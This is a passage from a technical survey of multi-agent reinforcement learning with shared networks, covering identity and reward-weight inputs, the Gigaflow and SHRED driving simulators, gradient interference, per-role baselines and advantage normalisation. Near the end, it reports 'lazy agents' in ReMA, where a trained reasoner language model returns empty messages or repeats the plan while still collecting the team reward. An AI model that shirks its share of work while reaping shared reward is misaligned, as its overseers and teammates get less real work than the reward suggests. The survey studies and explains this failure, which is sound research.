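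Identities and reward weights both work as labels in the warehouse, but they are not interchangeable. If robot 2 switches to fragile goods, a network that is given its identity still sends it down the short aisle, whereas a network that is given its new reward weights sends it down the long one without retraining. Reward weights also let the network handle a fifth robot without retraining. They don't help when agents have the same reward but need different actions. In the game with the 2/2ⁿ limit, all the agents would receive identical weights, so the limit would still apply unless the policy was also given an identity or something else that distinguishes the agents.

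Identity inputs are common in practice, and two recent papers comment on their effect. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Simple Spread, a team task in which agents have to cover different landmarks. The success rate rose from 55% to about 71% when each agent's input included its identity and its own previous action. Both figures come from a single training run. Because the two inputs were added together, the identity may not explain the whole gain. The agents could have used their previous actions to separate, like the robots that repeat themselves once they land in different aisles. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) controls all its simulated vehicles with one network and a one-hot index. It warns that this design may restrict the policy, but its simulations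 showed no loss in performance.

### One network for all road users

Reward-weight inputs have been tested at very large scale in simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to control every moving road user in Gigaflow, a simulator they built at Apple. The policy learned through self-play, interacting with copies of itself, without any recordings of human driving. Each simulated world holds up to 150 agents, which start at random places on a road map and try to reach their own random destinations.

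An agent earns reward for reaching its goals and for making progress in its lane. Its penalties include those for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing and harsh acceleration. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a separate set of weights for each agent. For example, the collision weight ranges from 0 to 3 and the red-light weight from 0 to 1. An agent with a red-light weight near 0 loses almost no reward for running a red light, and rare draws produce agents that are willing to drive against traffic.

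The network receives the reward weights of the agent it is controlling and the size and handling of that agent's body, but not any other agent's weights or destination. A driver therefore has to judge whether the car ahead is reckless from the way it moves, or keep enough distance that it doesn't matter. To make traffic even less predictable, the simulator sometimes blinds up to 5% of the agents to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake for no reason. The policy isn't trained on the experience of these impaired agents, but the other agents still have to drive among them.

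The system has about six million parameters, which is small by current standards, split evenly between the policy and the critic, a second network that estimates expected returns during training. The amount of experience was much larger. Eight graphics processors ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, and in just under ten days the agents made a trillion state transitions and drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. At the reported cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than about $8,000. Sharing one network helped make training this fast, because a single batched pass chooses the actions of all the agents.

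Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On CARLA, it averaged 94.7 out of 100 over three sets of routes, while the best specialist system averaged 88.3. On nuPlan, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. Waymax has no overall score, so they devised one from progress, collisions and off-road driving, and the policy scored 99.2 against 94.3. The benchmarks have different criteria for good driving. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is almost as severe as the penalty for hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan has no penalty for running one.

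These results are impressive for a single policy, but each benchmark scores one vehicle by the benchmark's own standards, so they don't measure how well the policy serves a hurried driver by that driver's standards. Measuring that would mean training a separate policy for one fixed set of reward weights and comparing its return with the shared policy's return at the same weights.

There is better evidence that the reward weights at least change behaviour in the intended direction. The team drew 200 random sets of reward parameters, ran the policy with each set in the same nuPlan scenes, and looked for the parameters that best explained the differences between the paths. Agents with a low comfort penalty took sharper turns. Agents with little reward for staying aligned with their lane would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind them, and agents with a strong preference for the lane centre accepted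 slower progress to avoid changing lanes.

Another test shows how unevenly one policy can treat its agents before training is finished. An obstruction closed several lanes of a motorway, so that vehicles under the shared policy had to merge into one lane. After a billion transitions only the vehicles on the right got through. After five billion most could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. It took a hundred billion transitions until all of them succeeded reliably. A benchmark average taken halfway would have hidden the fact that one group was stuck. (The groups differed in where they started, so this is not a test of different rewards.)

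The most quoted figure from the project is that the policy averages 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents. It comes from a calmer simulation with 50 agents per world and, most importantly, reward weights that put safety first for every agent. The figure is good evidence that the cautious setting works, but because all the drivers wanted the same things, it doesn't show how cautious and reckless drivers fare together.

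Other researchers have since adopted this design. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) trains a policy that takes randomised reward weights as input, so that it can drive cautiously or aggressively, and uses it to teach a second policy that drives from camera-like images. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi et al., 2026) trains directly on rendered camera views, without a teacher. It still gives the network the reward weights as numbers alongside the images, because the images can't show which rewards apply to an agent.

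### Separate heads for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists

A pedestrian in Gigaflow is in effect a very small car. Its footprint can be as small as 0.8 metres square, but it steers and accelerates by the same equations as a lorry, and its reward has the same terms. No weighting of those terms can express the rule that a pedestrian should keep off the road except at a crossing.

*SHRED*, which the company Applied Intuition released in October 2026 with researchers at Berkeley, gives each type of road user its own reward and its own equations of motion. Vehicles keep Gigaflow's reward, except that the penalty for a collision doubles if the other party is a pedestrian. Pedestrians have no lane to follow. They lose reward for every moment they spend on the road outside a crossing, and for exceeding a walking speed that varies from person to person. Cyclists earn a bonus for riding near the edge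 of the road. Within each type, the simulator still draws each agent's reward weights at random and shows them only to that agent.

All agents share the network's encoders, the layers that turn the map, nearby road users and traffic lights into a description of the scene. Each type of agent then has its own recurrent layer, which acts as short-term memory, its own output layer for actions and its own estimate of expected returns. Training normalises rewards separately for each type. Separate outputs suit the task because the types have different actions, with 12 for vehicles, 49 for cyclists and 50 for pedestrians. The whole network has 6.7 million parameters, only slightly more than Gigaflow's.

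The main test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and must simulate the next eight. A realism score of up to 1 measures how well the simulations match what the real road users did. On the 2023 version, *SHRED* scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619, although Gigaflow's pedestrians followed a hand-written script while *SHRED* controlled all three agent types with its learned policy.

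To find out where the realism comes from, the team trained versions with the differences between types removed. One version gives everybody the vehicle rewards, another gives everybody the pedestrian's equations of motion, and a third does both. These are the scores on the 2024 version of the challenge:

| Version of *SHRED* | Overall | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
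| One dynamics model for all | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| One reward set for all | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Both | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

Giving every agent the same rewards lowers the score by only 0.007, a fifth of the 0.035 lost when both differences are removed. Pedestrians' score falls the most, as expected when they are given a car's rewards, but only by 0.013. The two changes made separately lower the score by a total of 0.010, so most of the 0.035 loss appears only when they are combined. Part of that extra loss may have another cause, because the version with both changes also merges the type-specific parts of the network. Differences of a few thousandths may also be noise, since cyclists score higher with both changes than with either one alone.

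The version behind the 0.007 changes the agents' rewards, so that figure also doesn't measure the effect of failing to condition on them. A simulated pedestrian with a car's reward may maximize that reward and still not behave like a real pedestrian. An experiment on conditioning would keep the three reward functions, hide the agent's type and weights from the network, and measure each type's return.

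A comparison on InterPlan, a benchmark of awkward encounters such as jaywalkers and accident sites, isolates a different benefit. It pits the full *SHRED* policy against one trained for vehicles only, with the same vehicle rewards and dynamics, scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. The full policy scored 67.5 on the 80 official scenarios, compared with 54.2 for the vehicle-only policy. On a broader set of 335 scenarios, the full policy scored 70.1 and the vehicle-only policy 66.7. Since the vehicle rewards were the same, the improvement must come from learning alongside pedestrians and cyclists who pursue their own goals and react to the vehicle.

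### What an extra input cannot do

A policy can be given an agent's reward weights only if those weights are known. In Gigaflow and *SHRED*, the simulator draws the weights and passes them to the policy. When the agents stand for people, as in the language-model experiments with groups of annotators, someone first has to estimate what each person wants, and the accuracy of that estimate limits how well a conditioned policy can serve that person.

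The weights also have to lie within the range that training covered. The equation that lets every term in the average reach its maximum applies only to values of w that came up in training. Gigaflow's collision weight went up to 3 in training, and the safe setting behind the 17.5-year figure uses exactly 3. An operator who wanted an even more careful driver could enter 10, but the network never trained with that weight. Even inside the range, no training run can visit every combination of about a dozen reward parameters, so the network has to interpolate. Training also has to cover the behavior of the other agents, because a policy that has learned to share the road with Gigaflow's population of drivers may fail among traffic that behaves differently.

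No input to the policy can remove a conflict of interest between agents. Suppose two warehouse robots both need to charge and there is one charging bay. A robot that enters alone earns 1 and a robot that waits earns 0. If both enter, they block each other and earn 0. If the policy isn't told which robot it controls, each robot enters with the same probability p and has an expected reward of p(1 − p), which is at most ¼, so the two together earn at most ½ on average. If it is told, it can send robot 1 in and hold robot 2 back, or have them take turns, which raises the total to 1. The total cannot reach 2, because no joint action charges both robots at once.

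When robot 1 charges and robot 2 waits, robot 2's best-response gap is zero because entering would gain it nothing. Its gap to the ideal is 1, and closing that gap would mean taking the bay from robot 1. Terry and colleagues' guarantee that a single labelled policy is optimal for all agents requires each agent to have an optimal policy of its own that the shared policy can copy. Here, each robot does best by entering while the other stays away, which is impossible for both at once.

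The best expected total reward in three of the examples shows which input helps with what:

| Input to the shared policy | Four robots, different rewards | Two robots that need different aisles | Two robots, one charging bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3 | 1 | ½ |
| Reward weights | 5 | 1 | ½ |
| Identity | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the robots' ideals | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Even the entries where a label reaches the ideal describe only what a network can represent, and training may not find it. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a ten-step team game that rewards agents for choosing different actions. With two agents, the average reward was 0.50 for a shared policy without labels, 0.64 for a shared policy with them and 0.88 for separate policies. With sixteen agents, the figures were 0.06, 0.13 and 0.64. In the larger game, the label roughly doubled the shared policy's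 reward but left it far below that of separate policies, although the same network could in principle have matched them.

In a companion game that rewards identical actions, adding identities lowered the average score of sixteen agents from the maximum of 1.00 to 0.55. Without identities, the agents scored the maximum because a shared policy makes them act alike from the start. Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure to specialise to updates that pull the shared weights in opposing directions for different agents. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues likewise warn that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other's learning after the network can tell them apart.

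## What goes wrong when agents with different rewards update the same weights?

A shared network may not learn different behaviors for different agents, even when it receives identity labels. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to interference between the agents' updates, which gets worse when the network mixes the identity label with the rest of its input. Whether interference explains such failures in general depends on what goes into an update.

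### How a policy-gradient update works

Most systems in this field learn by policy gradients. The agents play some episodes with the current policy, and the training program records each observation, action and reward. For each action, it calculates the return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent received from then on. It then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, to get the advantage. It changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely in the same situation and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

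For n agents that share the weights θ, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives the direction of the change as

E[ Σᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ) · (Gᵢₜ − b(oᵢₜ)) ].

The factor ∇ log π_θ is the direction to move the weights to make agent i's action at step t more likely. Gᵢₜ is the agent's return from that step on, and b is the baseline. The outer sum runs over all agents, so their contributions add up to a single change in the weights.

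The baseline has no effect on the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the action. Action probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own actions is

Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0,

and multiplying by a constant b still gives zero. The baseline does affect the noise. Suppose an agent's return is 101 after a good action and 100 after a bad one. Without a baseline, each update strongly reinforces whatever the agent happened to do, and it takes many episodes for these pushes to cancel and leave the one-point difference. With a baseline of 100.5, the good action has an advantage of +0.5 and the bad one −0.5, so even a few episodes point in the right direction.

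### How updates cancel or drown each other

The unlabelled warehouse policy shows how updates can cancel. Suppose the policy has a single weight θ and picks the short aisle with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected update is p(1 − p) from an ordinary robot, which raises θ, and −2p(1 − p) from the fragile-goods robot, which lowers it. At p = ½, the three ordinary robots contribute +0.75 and the fragile-goods robot contributes −0.5, so θ rises on average by 0.25 times the step size. If the fragile-goods robot earned 3 in the long aisle, the expected update would be zero at every p, even though every robot earns more in one aisle than in the other.

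Labels remove the need for a compromise, but the updates still interact. Suppose each robot's θ is the sum of a weight that all robots share and a weight of its own. Starting from p = ½, the first update moves the shared weight by +0.25 and the fourth robot's own weight by −0.5. Its θ so moves by −0.25, half as far as it would if the robot had a policy to itself.

With ten ordinary robots, the shared weight moves by +2 and the fourth robot's θ moves by +1.5, towards the wrong aisle. If training continues in small steps, this robot's probability of taking the short aisle rises to about 80% before it starts to fall. By then the ordinary robots almost always choose their aisle, so their updates are small and the updates to the fourth robot's own weight can outweigh them. The policy eventually works for every robot, but stopping training early would leave the fourth robot worse off than when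 it started. When training relies on sampled episodes, the fourth robot may never learn to take the long aisle, because it almost always takes the short one and so gathers little evidence about the alternative.

An agent's update can also get lost when no other agent's update opposes it. If one agent's rewards are a hundred times larger than another's, its contributions to the shared weights are too, including their random part. That noise can hide the other agent's signal. Even with equal rewards, the way a program averages its loss affects how much each agent contributes. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) measures how this averaging divides a shared model's gradient among its roles.

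### One model on both sides of a game

Directly opposed rewards seem like the worst case for shared weights. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to play both sides of three two-player games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. They wanted to test whether reasoning practised in games carries over to mathematics and science questions. The prompt specifies which player the model is. The winner of each game receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a draw.

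The two players' returns add up to zero, so training on their sum would teach the model nothing. *SPIRAL* avoids this by weighting each player's moves by that player's own return. After a game, the winner's moves become more likely and the loser's become less likely, each in the positions where that player made them. One network can make both changes, as in chess, so opposed rewards don't have to produce opposed updates.

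The difficulty arises because the roles have different average returns. Suppose the player who moves first wins seven games out of ten, with no draws. The first player's average return is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. A baseline averaged over both players would be zero.

| Role and baseline | Advantage after a win | Advantage after a loss | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
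| First player, baseline 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| First player, baseline +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Second player, baseline 0 | +1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Second player, baseline −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

With a baseline of zero, training reinforces the first player's moves more often than not, whether they are good or bad, because moving first is an advantage. For the same reason, it tends to discourage the second player's moves. Using a separate baseline for each player removes this effect. A win as the second player then produces a larger update than a win as the first player, because it is less expected.

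Liu and colleagues call their version role-conditioned advantage estimation. The program keeps one baseline b for each combination of game and role. After a game in which that role's return was R, it sets

b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R,

and uses R − b as the advantage. The baseline mostly reflects the last twenty or so games, so it follows the model as its play changes.

The team compared the separate baselines with plain REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which uses no baseline. In a zero-sum game, this is equivalent to using one baseline averaged over both players, because that average is always zero. Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it was answering with little more than the word "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, and its general reasoning score fell from 44%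 to 40%. The gradients fluctuated at first, then fell to nearly zero after step 200. With separate baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters, the gradients were steady, and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, which fits the erratic phase. The near-zero gradients afterwards are expected from a model that writes almost the same short answer every time, since it no longer tries anything else that training could reinforce. But in the example above, replacing a zero baseline with separate ones reduces the average squared advantage by only 16%, from 1 to 0.84. If the first player won nine games in ten, it would fall to 0.36. Separate baselines therefore matter most when the roles are very unequal, and it would be surprising if a small reduction in noise prevented such a complete collapse.

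Stable training also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns in games will help it on other tasks. Liu and colleagues report that training on all three games raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, from 42.4% to 61.6%. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) kept the same baselines and reran the original method with its official code, but measured 45%, against 50% for the untrained model. Their own version, which gives more weight to games with abstract reasoning, reached 60%.

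### Agents with one reward but different averages

Agents can have different average rewards even when they are all rewarded in the same way. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that work on a task together. In the mathematics team, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt. In the search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information. If not, a search agent looks for more, and otherwise an answer agent writes the reply. All the agents in a team receive the same reward, based on whether the final answer is correct, but they differ in when and how often they are active.

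Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training language models. A team of agents attempts the same task several times, and the program computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards across these attempts. An attempt with reward R gets the advantage (R − μ)/σ, which the program applies to all the agents' outputs in that attempt.

Those statistics can describe an individual agent's rewards poorly. For instance, the search agent acts only when the verifier flags information as missing. If such attempts tend to fail, the mean reward for the search agent's outputs is lower than the group mean. Let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over agent k's outputs, counting an attempt twice if the agent acted twice in it.

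Feng, Zheng and colleagues then calculate the average squared size of the agent's gradient. Each output contributes (R − μ)/σ times a vector z, which shows how the output's probability depends on the weights. The average of the squared length is

E[ ‖z‖² (R − μ)²/σ² ] = E[‖z‖²] · E[(R − μ)²]/σ² + Δ.

The term Δ is the covariance between ‖z‖² and the squared advantage, which Feng, Zheng and colleagues say is usually small in practice. To find E[(R − μ)²] over the agent's own outputs, write R − μ as (R − μₖ) + (μₖ − μ) and square it:

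E[(R − μ)²] = σₖ² + 2(μₖ − μ) E[R − μₖ] + (μₖ − μ)² = σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)².

The middle term disappears because R − μₖ averages zero. Using the group's statistics therefore multiplies the squared gradient by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ².

Suppose a team makes 100 attempts and 90 of them succeed. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, μ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09. One agent acts once in each of ten attempts, of which three succeed, so μₖ = 0.3 and σₖ² = 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. The factor is

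(0.21 + 0.36)/0.09 ≈ 6.3,

which makes the agent's typical gradient about 2.5 times longer. An output in a failed attempt gets an advantage of −3 and one in a successful attempt gets +0.33. As most of the agent's attempts fail, its average advantage is −2, and training discourages nearly everything it does. With the agent's own statistics, a success counts +1.53 and a failure −0.65, which average zero.

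For these pass-or-fail rewards, the factor is 1 when half of all attempts succeed, whatever the agent's own success rate. The inflation appears when the overall success rate is far from one half. A team that usually succeeds is therefore most at risk from an agent it calls only when things go wrong.

Replacing (R − μ)/σ with (R − μₖ)/σₖ fixes this by bringing the factor back to 1. The scores below are the average percentage of correct answers over 16 tries per question.

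| Task and model | Weights | Group statistics | Per-agent statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
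| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Feng, Zheng and colleagues summarise this as relative gains of 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search, or 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from the last row. In that run, the search agent's gradient grew sharply until the calculation broke down, and the team of agents learned not to search at all. Without that row, the average search gain is about 1.8 points.

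The failed run used separate weights for each agent, so sharing weights can't have caused the failure. Bad normalisation can harm an agent even when it has its own network. An ablation on the same task tested the mean and standard deviation separately. Using each agent's own mean with the group's standard deviation raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, while using the group's mean with each agent's own standard deviation raised it to 42.9. Fixing the scale therefore helped more than fixing the mean. The method doesn't address other sources of instability, in particular the difficulty of determining which agent deserves credit for a success.

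The same formula applies when the agents do have different rewards, but the mismatch can be much larger. Suppose one agent earns 0 or 1 and another earns 0 or 100, each with equal probability. The pooled mean is 25.25 and the pooled standard deviation is about 43. The agent with small rewards then gets an advantage of −0.56 when it succeeds and −0.59 when it fails, so its updates hardly depend on whether it succeeded. With its own mean and standard deviation, the advantages would be +1 and −1. *SHRED* normalises rewards separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, which guards against this kind of mismatch.

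### Are conflicting gradients the main cause?

Baselines and scales affect how noisy and how large the updates are. The explanation by Tessera and colleagues concerns the direction of the updates. Researchers usually compare the directions of two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Negative similarities between gradients are easy to find. *MorphAct* (2026) compares gradients from different tasks in a robot-control model, and 48% of the comparisons were negative in the part that processes images and language. A single update on one task raised the loss on a median of 32 of the 64 other tasks. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats recurring negative similarities as confirmation that a model's skills interfere with each other.

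These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. Two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly at right angles, and their similarity is negative about half the time. We would also expect an update unrelated to the other tasks to hurt about half of them slightly. In *MorphAct*, even batches from the same task had negative similarity 39% of the time, nine percentage points less often than batches from different tasks. To learn whether conflict does damage, we have to look at the combined update and then at what happens when the conflict is removed.

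*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) studies phases of a task rather than different agents. A single controller works through a fixed schedule of phases, each with its own dynamics and rewards. The paper compares one network that receives the current phase and a clock as inputs, a separate network for each phase, and a network with shared layers and a separate output for each phase. It proves that the first network can represent anything the separate networks can, as Terry and colleagues did for labelled agents, so any difference in their results must come from learning.

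One experiment varies how much a pendulum's target angle differs across ten phases. The controller has to hold the pendulum at the target in each phase. At heterogeneity 0 all the targets are the same, and at 1 they are as far apart as the design allows. Scores are rewards per step, and values closer to zero are better.

| Heterogeneity | One network | Shared layers, separate outputs | Separate networks |
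|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.37 | −2.79 | −6.01 |
| 0.25 | −2.19 | −2.59 | −5.11 |
| 0.5 | −3.98 | −3.84 | −3.98 |
| 0.75 | −2.67 | −2.69 | −2.61 |
| 1 | −1.69 | −1.64 | −1.60 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because moving the targets also changes how hard they are to reach. One network is clearly best when the phases are alike, and separate networks are slightly better when the phases are very different. Separate networks do badly at the top of the table because all methods had five million steps of experience in total, so each separate network received only half a million. When Loussouarn and colleagues gave each separate network two million steps, the separate networks matched the single network at heterogeneity 0.

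The single network did much worse in a larger simulation, where high-altitude platforms move to provide mobile coverage as demand shifts between areas. Loussouarn and colleagues tried several network sizes with 20 phases.

| Policy for 20 phases | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| One network, standard size | 27.1 |
| One network, twice as wide | 24.3 |
| One network, four layers | 29.5 |
| One network, six layers | 29.0 |
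| One network, eight layers | 23.3 |
| Shared layers, separate outputs | 32.8 |
| Separate networks | 42.3 |

A shortage of parameters in the standard network therefore doesn't explain the gap. The comparison isn't quite even, since twenty separate networks have more parameters in total and very deep networks are hard to train with this method. More experience didn't close the gap either. After 20 million steps, the single network scored 30.1, still below the separate networks' 43.3 after five million.

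Removing conflict between the gradients helped only a little. PCGrad, which removes the part of each phase's gradient that opposes another phase's, raised the single network's score from 25.5 to 28.9 in a matched comparison. That closed about a fifth of the gap between its score and that of the separate networks.

The gradient measurements support the same conclusion. Loussouarn and colleagues divide the squared length of the summed gradient by the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. This ratio is 0 if the parts cancel completely and 1 if they are all at right angles. For the unlabelled warehouse robots, whose updates are in the proportions +1, +1, +1 and −2, it is 1²/7, or about 0.14. For the coverage network, it was between 0.95 and 1.05, depending on the number of phases. Between 44% and 60% of the pairs of phases had a negative similarity, but positive pairs offset them, and the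 combined update worked against at most 2% of the phases.

They call their own explanation gradient dilution. If M phases have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, the similarity between any one of them and the average is 1/√M. That is 0.71 for two phases and 0.22 for twenty, close to the measured 0.68 and 0.20. The average update improves every phase, but with twenty phases only a small part of it helps any one of them.

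Dilution fits the measurements well, but it can't fully explain why the single network falls behind. With the same total experience, the single network gets about twenty times as many updates as each separate network, which should roughly make up for its weaker push towards each phase. Loussouarn and colleagues also point to the difficulty of fitting many behaviours with one network, and another of their experiments supports this. They trained a single network to imitate the finished separate ones, and it scored 13.0, or 27.7 when they enlarged it and trained it for longer. Both scores are below the 30.1 that the single network reached by ordinary training.

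Similar gradient geometry can support different conclusions. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) finds that a language model's gradients for reasoning and for using tools are nearly at right angles, and concludes that their average is a compromise that is bad for both. Yet a small step along the average of two such gradients improves both, at half the rate of training each alone. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and for question answering were also nearly at right angles over the whole model, but performance on mathematics later dropped. The paper traces the damage to parts of the network that both subjects use. A measurement over all the weights can miss conflict in those parts, which is a reason not to treat the coverage result as final.

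The study's results may not carry over to agents for other reasons too. Phases follow one another, so the controller never has to satisfy two at once. Each phase also starts from the situation the previous one left, which gives the single network an advantage with no direct counterpart among agents acting at the same time. In one grid world, taking the larger reward left the controller behind a wall in the next phase. The single network learned to take a slightly smaller reward and stay on the correct side of the wall in 96% of episodes, while separate networks did so in 10%. Finally, agents change each other's surroundings as they learn, and nothing in the phase experiments does that.

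Conflicting gradients cause failure when the network can't tell its agents apart, as in the warehouse. The evidence is weaker for networks with labels. Tessera and colleagues found that separating the agents' gradients helped with up to 30 agents and coincided with less noisy updates, but their change to the network also affects how it combines identities with observations. The coverage simulation had a large gap even though the combined updates showed almost no harmful interference. Measuring the same ratio during training for labelled agents with different rewards would be a more direct test.

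### What normalisation can and cannot fix

Normalisation gives each agent's updates a similar size, so the choice of units doesn't matter in the unlabelled warehouse. An ordinary robot's reward has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the fragile-goods robot's has twice that. Dividing each robot's rewards by their standard deviation makes the expected update +√(p(1 − p)) from each of the three ordinary robots and −√(p(1 − p)) from the fragile-goods robot. The sum is always positive, so p goes to 1. Doubling the fragile-goods robot's rewards doesn't change this, whereas without normalisation it would send all four robots down the long aisle.

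The fourth robot still earns nothing after normalisation. The shared policy now depends on which reward most of the robots have, where before it also depended on the size of the rewards. No robot's owner agreed to either rule.

Agents with updates of equal size can still learn at different speeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained one language model on five tasks, including database queries and online shopping, and normalised advantages separately for each task. The model soon settled into fixed habits on the easy tasks while it was still exploring on the hard ones. Updates from the easy tasks discouraged exploration on the hard ones, and later updates from the hard tasks made behaviour on the easy ones random again. To prevent this, they set a separate limit for each task on how far one update can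 change the policy, tighter where the model has settled early and looser where it is still exploring.

Rescaling rewards does not remove a conflict of interest. In the example with one charging bay, suppose two labelled robots enter with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Robot 1 earns p₁(1 − p₂) on average, and the expected update from its own reward is p₁(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This is never negative, because robot 1 gains from entering when the other robot stays away and loses nothing otherwise. The same holds for robot 2. Both robots therefore learn to enter more often, and if they start out alike, they end up blocking each other nearly every time. Each robot's return then approaches zero, although they could earn ½ each by taking turns. Normalisation speeds this up. When each robot enters 90% of the time, dividing by the standard deviation of its reward makes its update towards entering 3.5 times larger.

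## What unintended behaviour results, and why does coordination suffer?

The two robots at the charging bay block each other because each is rewarded only for its own charging. With a team reward for every successful charge, a robot would learn to wait once the other was entering the bay more than half the time. But team rewards cause failures of their own, so for each failure we need to ask whether the agents would have behaved better if they had all received the same reward.

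### Language models that stop contributing

Lazy agents are the best-known failure under a team reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in ReMA, a method for training two language-model agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planner breaks the problem down and monitors progress, and a reasoner carries out the steps. They take turns and use the same weights with different prompts. The only reward is for the final answer, and the training program applies the resulting advantage equally to every turn.

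After training, the reasoner often sent back an empty message or just repeated the plan. To measure how much a step contributed, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the words of that step and checked how much its predictions for the next step changed. They expressed the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. (The measure captures influence, not quality, since a wrong step can also change what comes next.)

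The effect of this laziness on accuracy is less clear. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of three problems. Telling the agents in the prompt to avoid trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%. A comparison across seven benchmarks is more informative, and there the trained pair did worse than a single trained agent. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the ReMA pair averaged 52.0%, up from 50.2% for an untrained pair, but a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 55.1%.

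If the planner can solve most problems by itself, the reward hardly depends on the reasoner, so the advantage is a poor measure of whether the reasoner did well. Zhang and colleagues add a more specific cause. ReMA divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns T, to stop long exchanges from dominating. Suppose two attempts begin identically and both succeed, one in two turns and the other in six. With an advantage of 1, each turn of the short attempt counts ½ and each turn of the long one counts ⅙. Lazy exchanges tended to be shorter early in training, so their successes received stronger reinforcement.

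The paper proves that the shorter attempt gets the larger update unless the longer one's contribution, before division by length, is at least T_long/T_short times as large. It also states that when both attempts fail, the shorter one receives the smaller penalty. But dividing by length makes the shorter attempt's penalty larger. With an advantage of −1, for example, the weights are −½ for the short attempt and −⅙ for the long one. If short and long attempts at a problem succeed equally often, the stronger reinforcement and stronger penalties for short attempts cancel on average, because the advantages average zero. The division can therefore favour laziness only in combination with another factor, such as long exchanges going wrong more often.

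The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds a term to each step's advantage that measures the step's influence. Influence measured in a single attempt is noisy, so Dr. MAMR averages it over steps with similar meanings in other attempts. The reasoner can also produce a marker to discard its earlier output and start again. The reward for doing so is +1 if ignoring the old output makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite.

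With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training, and the average score rose to 58.4%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the average was 62.5%, against 58.1% for the single agent. ReMA's reward fell to zero after 150 training steps, while Dr. MAMR's stayed stable. Restoring the division lowered the score on the AMC23 competition problems from 62.5% to 55.0%, and removing the influence term lowered it to 52.5%. Both changes therefore seem to matter, though the theorem doesn't fully explain why removing the division helps.

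The two agents had the same reward, so different rewards cannot have caused this failure. The remedy gives them different training signals by rewarding each agent for something that depends on its own steps.

### Other failures in language-model teams

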